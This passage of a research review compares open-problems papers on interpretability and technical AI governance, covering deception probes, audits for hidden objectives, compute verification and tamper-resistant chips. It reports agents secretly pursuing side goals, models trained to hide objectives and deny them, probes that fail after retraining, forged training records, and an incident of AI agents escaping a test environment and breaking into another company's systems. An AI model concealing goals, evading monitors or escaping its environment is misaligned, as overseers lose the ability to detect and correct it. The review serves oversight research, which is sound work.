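On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a second goal, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%. The best text monitor, which read only the agent's actions, reached 97.7% and cost far more to run. The probe's lead is narrow, and the text monitors might have done better if they had seen the agent's reasoning.

The table's first three columns hold up well, since the probe involves no decomposition and nobody needs to know what it responds to. The fourth is more of a problem because deception covers a wide range of behaviour. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that deception differs so much between test sets that a single probe for all of it is hard to build. *AgentDecept* (2026) has separate targets for falsifying, concealing and equivocating. To deal with this variation, Hollinsworth and colleagues drew their transcripts from 28 sources, but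 they also narrowed the target to statements the model believes to be false. Their probes are therefore not meant to catch an agent that misleads people with true statements.

The last column may be too optimistic. Monitoring a finished model doesn't require understanding how it was trained, but further training can break the monitor. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes did worse than guessing on unfamiliar material (average AUROC 0.376) after the models were trained further by reward. The models had not necessarily lost the information. In the paper's own experiments, probes fitted only to cases where the model complied had an AUROC near zero, but probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases scored a perfect 1. Developers would at least have to retest a monitor after each round of training, and might have to rebuild it.

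According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), some probes detect that a model is working under instructions to deceive, whether or not it then succeeds. These probes are useful for spotting bad intentions but not for deciding whether a particular answer is true.

False alarms could be the largest practical difficulty. In one test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, then among 100,000 denials the probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies and raise about 3,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 33 would be real. A developer could accept that if each alarm triggered a second, more careful check, but not if each alarm shut the agent down.

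### Which uses matter most for safety

Sharkey and colleagues mostly list these uses without ranking them, but they make two comparisons. They call predicting a system's behaviour "more challenging but also more desirable" than monitoring it. They also suggest that detecting unsafe cognition "may be a particularly important use case", because other areas of machine learning already work on controlling behaviour, while interpretability is perhaps the only one that tries to understand the mechanisms behind it. The first comparison is about how much a result would be worth and the second is about where interpretability researchers have an advantage, so neither ranks the uses by importance to safety. The list also includes making models cheaper and more capable, which would probably come near the bottom of such a ranking.

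The paper's claims about the field's overall value are fairly modest. Progress "promises to provide greater assurance over AI system behavior", and understanding "would enhance several human abilities", such as control and monitoring. "Greater" implies that some assurance already exists, so this describes interpretability as helpful rather than necessary. The claim closest to necessity is that predicting behaviour in new situations is "difficult (arguably impossible)" without understanding a model's internals. There is no argument in the paper for "arguably impossible", and evaluators predict plenty of ordinary behaviour from tests alone. The claim is more plausible for situations very unlike the tests.

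The example of two models giving the same denial suggests a narrower claim about what is necessary. When a lie and an honest answer have the same wording and the reasoning is hidden, nobody can tell them apart from the text. Someone has to look inside the model or find out how its developers trained it. But a probe can look inside without explaining any mechanism, so the example supports access to activations more than reverse engineering.

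Sharkey and colleagues admit that their field has not settled which goals to pursue or how to measure success. They also report that interpretability has so far yielded few tools that make leading systems safer in practice. They quote the philosopher Maya Krishnan's objection that if the real aim is fairness or safety, treating interpretability as the problem rules out other solutions in advance. In response, they propose comparing interpretability tools with alternatives in every safety application, as Hollinsworth and colleagues later did with text monitors. They would not drop a tool merely because it fails to outperform the alternatives, since one that comes close might surpass them with further progress, and a weaker tool can still add to a stronger one.

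Commercial interests may also affect which goals the field chooses. Companies do much of the research, publish selectively and often have a financial stake in the results. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation by saying that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, a claim Sharkey and colleagues say is false.

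## How the technical AI governance paper sorts its problems

Much of technical AI governance is work that helps officials check claims, such as a company's claim that its models are no longer black boxes. Reuel and colleagues define the field broadly because they take governance to include more than regulation. Bucknall (2025), one of the paper's two lead authors, points out in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* that officials also need good information when they buy an AI system or decide not to regulate at all.

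### What belongs to the field

Reuel and colleagues describe three ways technical work helps governance. It can identify where someone needs to intervene, inform the choice between actions, and enhance the options by supplying tools that make a rule easier to enforce or comply with.

Watermarks, hidden signals that let others recognise text or images as AI output, are one example. Measuring how much AI-written text reaches a website helps identify whether there is a problem. Testing whether watermarks survive editing informs the choice between requiring them and trying something else. Designing a watermark that is harder to remove enhances the options.

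Watermarks are also Bucknall's example of policy getting ahead of the technology. Policymakers promoted them when nobody was certain that a robust scheme was possible, and he notes that people can reword a text. One common design uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model then favours one of the halves. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 will come from the favoured halves by chance, give or take 7. A watermarked text of that length might have 140, which fewer than one human-written text in ten million would reach by chance. If someone rewords half the watermarked text, the expected number falls to 120. A university that treated a count of 120 or more as proof of AI use would wrongly accuse the writers of about one in 350 honest essays.

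The definition excludes technical work that directly makes AI systems safer, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it would include a method for checking a developer's claims about those refusals. Reuel and colleagues qualify the exclusion in a footnote, and the boundary is hard to draw even within their own catalogue, because whether a technique counts as governance can depend on who wants it and why. For example, the catalogue includes unlearning, which a developer might use to make a model safer but which a court might also order because the developer had no right to some of the training data.

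Because of this exclusion, any order in the paper can only be an order among governance problems.

### How the authors built the grid

Reuel and colleagues sort their problems into a grid. The columns, which they call targets, follow the production of an AI system from data and compute (computing power) through models and algorithms to deployment. The rows are capacities, which Bucknall explains as things a policymaker might want to be able to do with each target:

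- Assessment means evaluating systems and their effects.
- Access means letting outsiders use or examine models, data and other resources without giving up privacy or security.
- Verification means checking claims that developers make about their systems.
- Security means protecting the parts of a system from theft, tampering and unauthorised use.

Two further capacities, operationalization and ecosystem monitoring, apply to all the targets at once. The table lists the main problems in each cell of the grid in simplified wording.

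| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding problematic data; analysing huge datasets; tracing behaviour back to data | Specifying which chips and clusters matter; classifying workloads | Reliable and efficient evaluations; testing agents | Measuring effects on users and society |
| Access | Private access for outsiders; keeping test questions out of training | Reducing unequal access to compute | Access for outside researchers and auditors | Access to records of use |
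| Verification | Checking what a model trained on | Checking where chips are and what they compute | Checking a model's properties; systems that change; proof of learning | Audits that others can check; recognising AI-generated content |
| Security | Preventing extraction of training data | Security features in hardware; tamper-resistant chips; enforcing limits on use | Preventing theft; shared control; unlearning | Detecting attacks; models that resist modification; controlling dangerous uses |

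A grid like this helps readers notice areas they have overlooked. Someone who thinks of AI oversight as testing models will see that three other columns also need assessment. The grid is less useful for showing how problems connect, because a technique that helps with several of them has no cell of its own. Cryptography, for example, could help auditors examine private data, developers prove what they trained on, and chips sign their records.

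In an appendix on their method, Reuel and colleagues use the phrase "technical prerequisites". A technical prerequisite for a policy is something that must exist before the policy can work. It may not depend on any other technical problem in the grid, so the phrase does not by itself imply an order among the problems.

The paper's structure changed little between its two versions. Bucknall had already presented the same definition, the three ways of helping and the grid with its two cross-cutting capacities in a talk a week before Reuel and colleagues released the first version in July 2024. The journal version, published nine months later in 2025, added David Bau and Paul Bricman as authors. Neither version ranks the problems.

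### Recognising a training run

Reuel and colleagues list the classification of workloads as a problem under the assessment of compute. A cloud company may rent out thousands of chips without knowing what its customers compute on them. If a government wanted the company to report very large training runs, the company would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work such as weather simulation, preferably without reading its customers' code or data.

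The company can see how many chips a job uses, how long it runs, how much power it draws and how much data the chips exchange. In ordinary training, the chips process a batch of examples, pool their results to update the weights, and start on the next batch. Network traffic therefore comes in regular bursts that may continue for weeks. The amount of inference depends on demand, so it might rise during the day and fall at night.

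These patterns may be enough to classify a customer's work if the customer isn't trying to disguise it. A customer who wanted to avoid a report could split a job among several cloud companies or add unnecessary computation to change the pattern. Some training is hard to recognise even when nobody is disguising it. In reinforcement learning, a language model may generate many answers to a question and be trained on the score each one receives. Much of the computing goes into generating the answers, which looks like inference from outside.

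### Examining data without receiving it

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many medical records a training set contains. The developer doesn't want to hand over the data, which may be private, copyrighted or commercially valuable. The auditor could instead send a program for the developer to run on its own computers, and the developer would return only the result.

Even a result can reveal something private, and Bucknall mentions research on privacy-enhancing technologies that could help outsiders gain access safely. One of these, differential privacy, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S. The method M that produces the result must satisfy

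P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

P is probability, and ε is a number the two sides agree on. With ε = 0.1, adding a record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. For a simple count, the usual method is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 here. If the auditor receives the answer 12,008, she can be confident that there are about 12,000 medical records.

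With the same noise, she could not reliably tell whether the developer had trained on the ten questions of a small safety test, because the answers for a true count of ten and a true count of zero would overlap too much. She could repeat the query 100 times and average the answers, but the privacy losses add up. After 100 queries the total ε is 10, and since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, almost no privacy guarantee remains. How much privacy to give up for more detail is partly a political decision.

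The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran her program on the real training set and not on a cleaned copy. Checking this is a problem in a different cell, verification of training data. Private access is useful without that check if she trusts the developer, but an adversarial audit requires both the access and the check.

### Proving how a developer trained a model

Proof of learning, which Reuel and colleagues place under the verification of models, is meant to show that a particular training run produced a particular model. Jia and colleagues proposed the idea in 2021. Training changes the weights W slightly at each step t:

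W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇L(W(t); B(t))

B(t) is the batch of examples for that step, and L measures the model's error on the batch. ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the other way, and η sets how far they move.

The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the batches and settings. An inspector chooses one of the saved points, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result W′ with what the developer saved. She accepts that stretch of the record if

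‖W′(t+k) − W(t+k)‖ ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for small rounding differences between chips, which can grow from step to step. Because the inspector repeats only a few stretches, the check takes much less computation than the training run did.

The tolerance is also a weakness. Later researchers constructed false records that passed such checks and took less computation to produce than honest training. A smaller δ would stop some forgeries, but it might also reject an honest developer whose chips differ from the inspector's. The inspector also needs the training batches, so a developer with secret data would need a private way to provide them. Returning noisy counts, as in the previous problem, would not work here because the inspector has to repeat the calculation exactly.

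### Chips that their owners cannot alter

An inspector could learn what a chip has computed if the chip kept a log and signed it with a secret key stored inside, because a forged log would lack a valid signature. However, the chip sits in its owner's building, and the owner may have months to attack it. The owner could open the package and read the key with fine probes, or disturb the power supply so that the chip skips a security check. Once the owner has the key, they can sign forged logs.

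Engineers can build an enclosure that shows whether someone has opened it, but this helps only if an inspector checks it. They can also make the enclosure harder to open, which delays an intruder. Or they can add sensors that destroy the key when they detect an intrusion, but a routine repair could then ruin an expensive chip. Bank-card terminals have had protection like this for years. AI chips are harder to seal because they give off a lot of heat and technicians need to reach the equipment around them.

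Tamper resistance matters for several cells of the grid. It would make logs of computation more believable, help prove where a chip is, and let a developer show which model it ran. Whether much of technical governance requires it depends on who holds the chips. If a cloud company that the inspector trusts holds them, she can use the company's own records instead.

### The two capacities without columns

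Operationalization means turning an aim into requirements that somebody can follow. Bucknall describes a progression from aims and principles through regulation to standards, with each step needing more technical detail. For example, "models must be safe before release" is an aim, and a standard would have to specify which tests to run, how many times, and which result should stop the release. Reuel and colleagues also include deployment corrections in this category, meaning the steps a developer takes when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. Switching the model off is harder if a hospital depends on it than if it is a toy chatbot.

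Operationalization depends on assessment, as the test requirements show. Bucknall notes that evaluators have to repeat tests to reach statistical significance, which raises the cost. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs. Testing to a high level of precision may therefore be affordable only for the largest companies, or only for a few of the risks that officials care about.

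Ecosystem monitoring covers trends across the industry, including where chips come from, how much energy AI uses and which developments are likely next. This is often difficult because nobody outside the companies has the information. Bucknall cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford scored how much developers disclose. The average score was 89% for capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for efforts to reduce the risks, and 15% for effects on society.

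Bucknall suggests that developers may score low on effects because they lack good ways to measure them and so don't know what they are, rather than because they are hiding something. If so, a disclosure rule would produce little information until someone solved the measurement problem in the deployment column. The risk figures may have a different explanation, since developers have commercial reasons to say little about what could go wrong.

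Incident reporting has a similar gap, since most collections contain only incidents that are already public. A confidential reporting system could capture more, but its designers would first have to decide what information to collect and how to protect the people who supply it.

### Why there is no ranking

Reuel and colleagues decline to rank policies, and it would be hard to rank these problems without doing so. A government that wants to restrict chip exports cares a great deal about where chips are located. One that mainly worries about biased hiring software has little use for that information and would probably put access to records of how employers use the software first. The paper's sections are also self-contained, so no argument builds from one row to the next.

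The aims can also conflict. Reuel and colleagues warn of a tension between broad access and security. An auditor with a copy of a model's weights can run tests that a chat window doesn't allow, including tests of the model's internals, but each extra copy could be stolen. Having the auditor work on the developer's servers reduces this risk, but it also lets the developer watch what is tested. Research that improves secure remote access helps with both aims. Ranking one above the other is a political choice that the grid leaves open.

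The nearest the paper comes to picking favourites is an appendix written as a policy brief. The summary by Reuel and colleagues gives four takeaways:

- Many governance proposals rely on evaluations, but current ones lack robustness, reliability and validity.
- Hardware mechanisms might provide private access, verify the use of compute or confirm audit results, but for these purposes they are "largely unproven".
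- Shared research infrastructure could help outsiders study large datasets and examine models.
- Monitoring the AI ecosystem "has already proven crucial" for keeping policymakers informed.

According to the takeaways, evaluations deserve attention because so many policies already assume that they work, and monitoring does because it has been useful in the past. Little has been proven in hardware research, and the brief doesn't say whether that is a reason to fund it or avoid it. A funder could reasonably conclude either.

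Its recommendations are equally broad. Funders should open calls for technical governance research and draw on expertise in neighbouring fields. Policymakers should work with technical experts to define feasible objectives. Government AI safety institutes should do their own research, and not only on evaluations, and international summits and bodies should give the field more attention. These recommendations support giving the whole field more money and people, but they would not help a safety institute with five new researchers decide where to put them.

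Reuel and colleagues also reject a "techno-solutionist" approach, which treats technical tools as enough to solve governance problems. Even with a perfect way to locate chips, for example, a government would still have to decide whether to restrict them, and would need staff to investigate when one goes missing.

### Checking a claim about compute

The dependencies that the grid leaves out appear when one policy needs several cells. Some rules impose extra duties on developers whose models took more than a threshold amount of computation to train, which the European Union's AI Act sets at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴, just under that threshold, and a regulator wants to check the figure.

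The developer says that its model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to process it and four to work out how the parameters should change. The total is about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the claim is at least consistent.

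**What to count.** Now suppose that an older model with 400 billion parameters wrote 3 trillion of the tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer is over the line only if the rule counts these operations, which bring the total to 1.14 × 10²⁵. Measurement can't settle the claim until somebody writes that counting rule, which is part of operationalization.

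Bucknall uses thresholds to explain why policymakers and technical experts have to go back and forth. The experts propose what a threshold should count, and policymakers see which models it would cover. If policymakers wanted to cover only a handful of models and the proposal covers dozens, they send it back. The rule may therefore change while researchers are building the tools to enforce it.

A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 26 days for the declared run, and about 3,200 chips could cross the threshold in 90 days. The regulator can use figures like these to decide which clusters are big enough to examine. Workload classification would then help find undeclared training runs within those clusters.

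Suppose the developer had its 10,000 chips for 60 days, long enough to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. The developer says the chips spent 26 days training the model and the other 34 serving customers. The regulator has to verify this and also check that the developer had no other chips, which is why chip location and sales records matter. Proving that a developer stayed below a limit requires some assurance about everything else it could have run, whereas evidence of one run is enough to prove that it used at least a certain amount of compute.

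A complete account of the chips would not show whether the declared run produced the model that the developer is selling. Proof of learning could link the two. Repeating 1% of the run would occupy the same 10,000 chips for about six hours, which is expensive but possible. The regulator would need access to the training batches and would have to check that the run started from random weights, not from an existing model whose training the developer did not declare. The method would not show how much compute the older model used to write the 3 trillion tokens.

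Logs from chips that the developer controls are only as reliable as the chips are tamper-resistant. The security row therefore comes last in the argument, although every step before it may depend on whether the chips resist tampering.

| Step | Cell of the grid | What it contributes | Prerequisite or enabler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operationalization | A rule for what counts | Prerequisite for a verdict |
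| 2 | Assessment of compute | Which clusters and jobs to examine | Enabler; close to a prerequisite for finding undeclared runs |
| 3 | Verification of compute | What the chips did and where they were | Prerequisite for a firm upper limit |
| 4 | Access to data | The batches needed to repeat part of the run | Prerequisite for proof of learning |
| 5 | Verification of models | A link between the run and the model | Enabler, unless the developer may have swapped models |
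| 6 | Security of compute | Logs that the owner cannot forge | Prerequisite only if no trusted party holds the records |

This is the order in which one check runs, but researchers could not plan their work in the same order. Tamper-resistant features have to be inside the chips before training begins, and chips take years to design and replace. The developer also has to save its training record during the run, since nobody can reconstruct it reliably afterwards. A regulator who settled the counting rule before asking for better hardware might wait several years to enforce the rule.

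Less evidence is also needed when the claimed total is further from the threshold. A developer that has only ever had 500 such chips would need to run them continuously for about 19 months to reach 10²⁵ operations. If the regulator is satisfied that the developer rented no others, invoices and electricity bills are enough to show that a six-month project stayed below the threshold, without proof of learning or special chips.

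## Where interpretability and technical governance depend on each other

A regulator can check how much compute a developer used without looking inside the model. But to check a developer's claim that the model has no hidden objective, an auditor may have to look inside. This requires access to the model's weights or activations, which is a technical governance problem, and a reliable way to read them, which is an interpretability problem. Each of the two open-problems papers discusses both problems.

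### What the interpretability paper offers policymakers

Sharkey and colleagues observe that plans for governing frontier AI rarely specify how understanding a model's mechanisms would help carry them out. For example, in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI committed in 2023 to reducing biological risks but gave few details about how. Interpretability might provide one way, by making models unlearn knowledge about biological weapons. Sharkey and colleagues are unsure whether progress in interpretability will improve governance, mostly because of the field's own unsolved problems.

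They suggest several ways it could help, many of them tied to duties that already exist in law:

- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Interpretability could help evaluators bring out dangerous abilities and notice when a model underperforms on purpose.
- The same law requires those developers to report incidents. A monitor on a model's internals could detect some of them. Because developers can log every input and internal state, investigators could also work out which features of an input led to the incident, and then build monitors for similar cases.
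- European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, which might be easier to provide.
- Developers could find and remove copyrighted works that a model can reproduce word for word.
- Evidence from inside models could settle some disputes about risk, such as whether training can produce a model with a goal of its own that its developers never intended. Companies and governments would then have more time to prepare.

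"More speculatively", in their words, interpretability could help verify that companies comply with national rules or that states comply with a treaty.

Sharkey and colleagues phrase nearly all of this with "could" or "may", so they present interpretability as something that could help governance. That seems right, since most of these duties can be met in other ways. A publisher can test for copied text by prompting the model with the start of a novel. Someone refused a loan probably wants to know which facts about her counted against her, and an account of attention heads may not tell her. Sharkey and colleagues' discussion of policy doesn't cover what governance could do for interpretability, such as getting outside researchers access to frontier models.

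### What the governance paper says about model internals

Reuel and colleagues mention interpretability mainly as one proposed way to improve evaluations. Behavioural tests can establish only a lower bound on how harmfully a model might behave. If a model doesn't do something during a test, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. Evaluators also can't try every input. GPT-2 has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains perhaps 10⁸⁰ particles.

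Evaluations that study a model's mechanisms might avoid this limit, but Reuel and colleagues describe them as "largely untested in practice". They add that any interpretation simplifies the system it describes. Interpretability might therefore help with evaluations, but they do not say that evaluators need it.

"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" is firmer about access, which it calls "a fundamental requirement" of outside research and evaluation. This means access to the model in general, which need not include its activations. The paper calls for research into which audits are possible at each level of access, because different audits need different amounts. It also suggests that robust methods for evaluating a model from its outputs alone would make outside audits more comprehensive. If those methods became good enough, some auditors would not need to see the model's internals.

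Reuel and colleagues don't mention interpretability when they discuss how to verify a model's properties. They look to formal verification, which engineers have used on neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, but they concede that it remains largely untested for advanced models. As Section 3 described, the interpretability paper states plainly that formal verification of large models depends on interpretability, because it would take far more understanding than anyone has.

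Reuel and colleagues also include, as an example research question, how to standardise safety requirements "given an insufficient explanatory understanding of model behavior". A standards body could work on this question before interpretability research provides that understanding.

Both papers say that looking inside a model can reveal things that tests miss, but their agreement is not fully independent. They share two authors, Stephen Casper and David Bau, and both cite work that Casper led in 2024 on the limits of testing models from outside.

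### An auditor looks for a hidden objective

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model has no hidden objective. A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues in some situations and conceals when asked about it, such as favouring one country's interests in its advice. The regulator asks an outside auditor to confirm the developer's claim.

The auditor first has to negotiate access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several kinds. Black-box access lets her send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and all the activations, and grey-box access lies in between. "Outside-the-box" access is separate and covers training data, source code, logs, internal documents and permission to fine-tune the model. In practice, developers decide what access outsiders get, and they often grant only black-box access.

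Even after a serious incident, outside investigators may get little access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their seven questions were agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

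Developers have reasons to be careful about giving auditors access to a model. A copy of the weights could be stolen, and more limited access can also leak information. Reuel and colleagues cite a demonstration that a language model's raw output scores reveal the width of its internal layers, which companies may want to keep secret. One possible solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can prove which program it is running. Combined with cryptography that splits a computation between several parties, it might let the auditor test a model without seeing the unencrypted weights. Reuel and colleagues also want the developer to learn nothing about the audit. A developer who knew the auditor's tests could train the model to pass them.

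Even if the auditor gets the activations, she cannot train a probe for an objective she doesn't know. She could ask the model many questions about its aims and use a probe for lying, like the one in Section 3. Or she could look through a sparse dictionary for latents that seem out of place. If she can't train a dictionary herself, she would have to use the developer's and trust that it is complete.

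She then needs to know whether her method works on this model. To test this, the developer could fine-tune some copies of the model to have various hidden objectives, leave other copies alone, and not tell her which are which. This requires outside-the-box access, which is again a governance problem. Even if she found the objective in all of 20 copies with planted objectives, her method could still miss up to about one objective in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level. The planted objectives may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Reuel and colleagues recommend using planted properties to check evaluations, but warn that simpler stand-in models are of little use for properties that only the most capable models have.

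Finally, the regulator has to know that the developer is selling the model the auditor examined. Reuel and colleagues describe a scheme in which secure hardware issues a certificate for the audited system and sends a matching one with each answer to a user. If the system changed at all, the certificates would no longer match. But the scheme requires a lot of computation, and developers may update their models more often than anyone can audit them.

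The auditor's work therefore alternates between governance and interpretability. She needs access to apply an interpretability method, more access to test it, and a verification tool so that users can rely on her result.

### Experiments with planted objectives

Researchers have rehearsed parts of this audit in auditing games, where one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and others try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the team limited to an API did not.

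This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability. The successful team had white-box access and part of what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls outside-the-box access. It could study activations, read the model's training data, or use one to guide a search of the other. To separate the effects of the two kinds of access, an experimenter would have to give some teams only the weights and others only the data.

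The distinction matters because reading training data takes a different skill and raises its own governance problems. An auditor may be able to search a small fine-tuning set, but Reuel and colleagues note that datasets for training large models commonly run to tens of terabytes and that the tools for searching them are rudimentary. Reading the data might also reveal nothing. If a developer rewards a model for pleasing users and it learns to flatter them, the data may not contain any document that mentions flattery.

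In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger follow-up test. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or inventing citations. They trained half the copies on chat transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. Because the models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, they then trained them not to, using a milder and a tougher method, which produced 56 models.

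The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. At the end of each trial it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
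| Chat and many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and many answers whose opening words the agent's helper had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second AI model to write varied prompts, and none used activations. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than chatting. The agent's five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any group. Tools that had helped with easier models often made the agent do worse on harder ones.

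These results are evidence against, but don't refute, the expectation of Sharkey and colleagues that an auditor who can probe a network directly will be much more successful. The sparse autoencoder tool showed the agent features from 50 generic prompts at a single layer, and a skilled person could have chosen more revealing prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored, lost among irrelevant details, or failed to turn into a guess, so a better auditor might get more from the same tools. None of the 13 set-ups gave the agent the training data, so the question left by the 2025 game is still open.

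Models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training on documents from Marks and colleagues, whose earlier auditing game may therefore have used one of the kinds of model that are easier to audit.

### Finding an objective and ruling one out

The auditors in these experiments knew that there was something to find. A regulator's auditor has to determine whether there is anything to find, and failing to find it is weaker evidence of its absence than it may seem.

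Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%:

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045

Four audits that found nothing would bring it down to about 0.3% if they were independent, but audits with the same tools tend to miss the same things. With chat alone, the agent in *AuditBench* recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Given summaries of conversations from an automated testing program called Petri, it did worse on animal welfare (37 runs) and better on deference (41).

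A second audit is therefore worth more if it uses a different kind of tool. This may be the best current argument for interpretability in auditing, because a method that succeeds less often overall can still add a lot if it catches what the prompting methods miss. The average success rates don't show whether the interpretability tools do this.

### Whether the dependence is circular

Interpretability researchers want access to frontier models because most of their work has been on smaller ones, and their methods may not carry over. A developer may reasonably be reluctant to open its most valuable asset to methods that nobody has shown to work on such a model. If developers withheld access until they had that evidence, researchers could not produce it.

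In practice they don't have to wait. Sheshadri and colleagues used open-weight models for *AuditBench* and released the altered versions. Goyal and colleagues measured how audits depend on access, using four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters for the part on lie detection. Such an experiment needs every level of access and knowledge of the right answers, and no frontier developer would have had to provide either. Researchers inside AI companies can also test methods on their employers' best models, as OpenAI researchers did with dictionaries for GPT-4, but outsiders then have to take much of the result on trust.

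Limited access can also be enough to make progress. Goyal and colleagues found that, for lie detection, giving the auditor a first hidden layer made the crucial difference. This seems to be the layer closest to the model's output, since they added layers from the output inwards. More data and a larger probe helped modestly. On kinds of lies the probe had not been trained on, a larger probe helped, but deeper access did not always help. Goyal and colleagues note that better methods might achieve more with the same access, so these results are a minimum for what that access allows.

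How much access an auditor needs also depends on what she is checking. Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's internals was decisive for detecting when a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, data and compute mattered more. Goyal and colleagues ran both tests on small classifiers they had trained, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models.

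The best tools in *AuditBench* required the ability to write the first words of the model's answer or to remove the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, but they did not require access to activations. A developer can give an auditor these options without offering them in its public service or revealing any weights.

Interpretability researchers can improve their methods without full access to frontier models, and developers can widen access before the methods are reliable, so the dependence is not truly circular. Wider access and better methods each help enable the other, much like the lie detector and the confirmed lies in Section 1.

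The auditor needs some access to the model to find a hidden objective, but she may not need interpretability, since prompting alone sometimes works. Ruling one out with high confidence in a frontier model probably requires both deep access and an interpretability method validated on that model or a very similar one. In that case, progress on one cannot fully replace progress on the other.

A developer could begin by giving auditors control over the prompt format and the activations of one layer. If the auditors then found objectives that the developer had planted in copies of the model, the case for giving them more access would be stronger.

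## Where expert surveys and research agendas rank the two subfields

Work on better access for auditors and better ways to read activations competes for money with many other kinds of safety research. Good overviews of the field already existed, including the governance paper, the 2025 Singapore Consensus and the 2025 International AI Safety Report, but none explicitly ranked research directions. Researchers led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, therefore surveyed experts on which directions they would fund first and published the results in *Expert Survey*.

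### What 53 experts thought

The IAPS team divided technical research into 105 areas, grouped into 20 categories, drawing partly on Reuel and colleagues' catalogue. They invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers the team had picked as examples of work in each area. Of these, 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Among those who gave their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy or governance.

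Respondents chose the categories they knew. For each area, they marked their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million more over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

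An area's score is the product of its two average ratings, so the maximum is 25. The IAPS researchers dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement and ranked the other 76. The table shows the top five areas and those closest to the two open-problems papers. Some names are simplified.

| Place | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
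| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 12 | Mechanisms and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
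| 23 | Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 |
| 39 | Eliciting what a model knows but does not say | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| 44 | Access control for model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 48 | Tamper-proof hardware | 3.57 | 3.57 | 12.76 |
| 49 | Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 12.50 |
| 55 | Foundations of interpretability, including superposition | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 |
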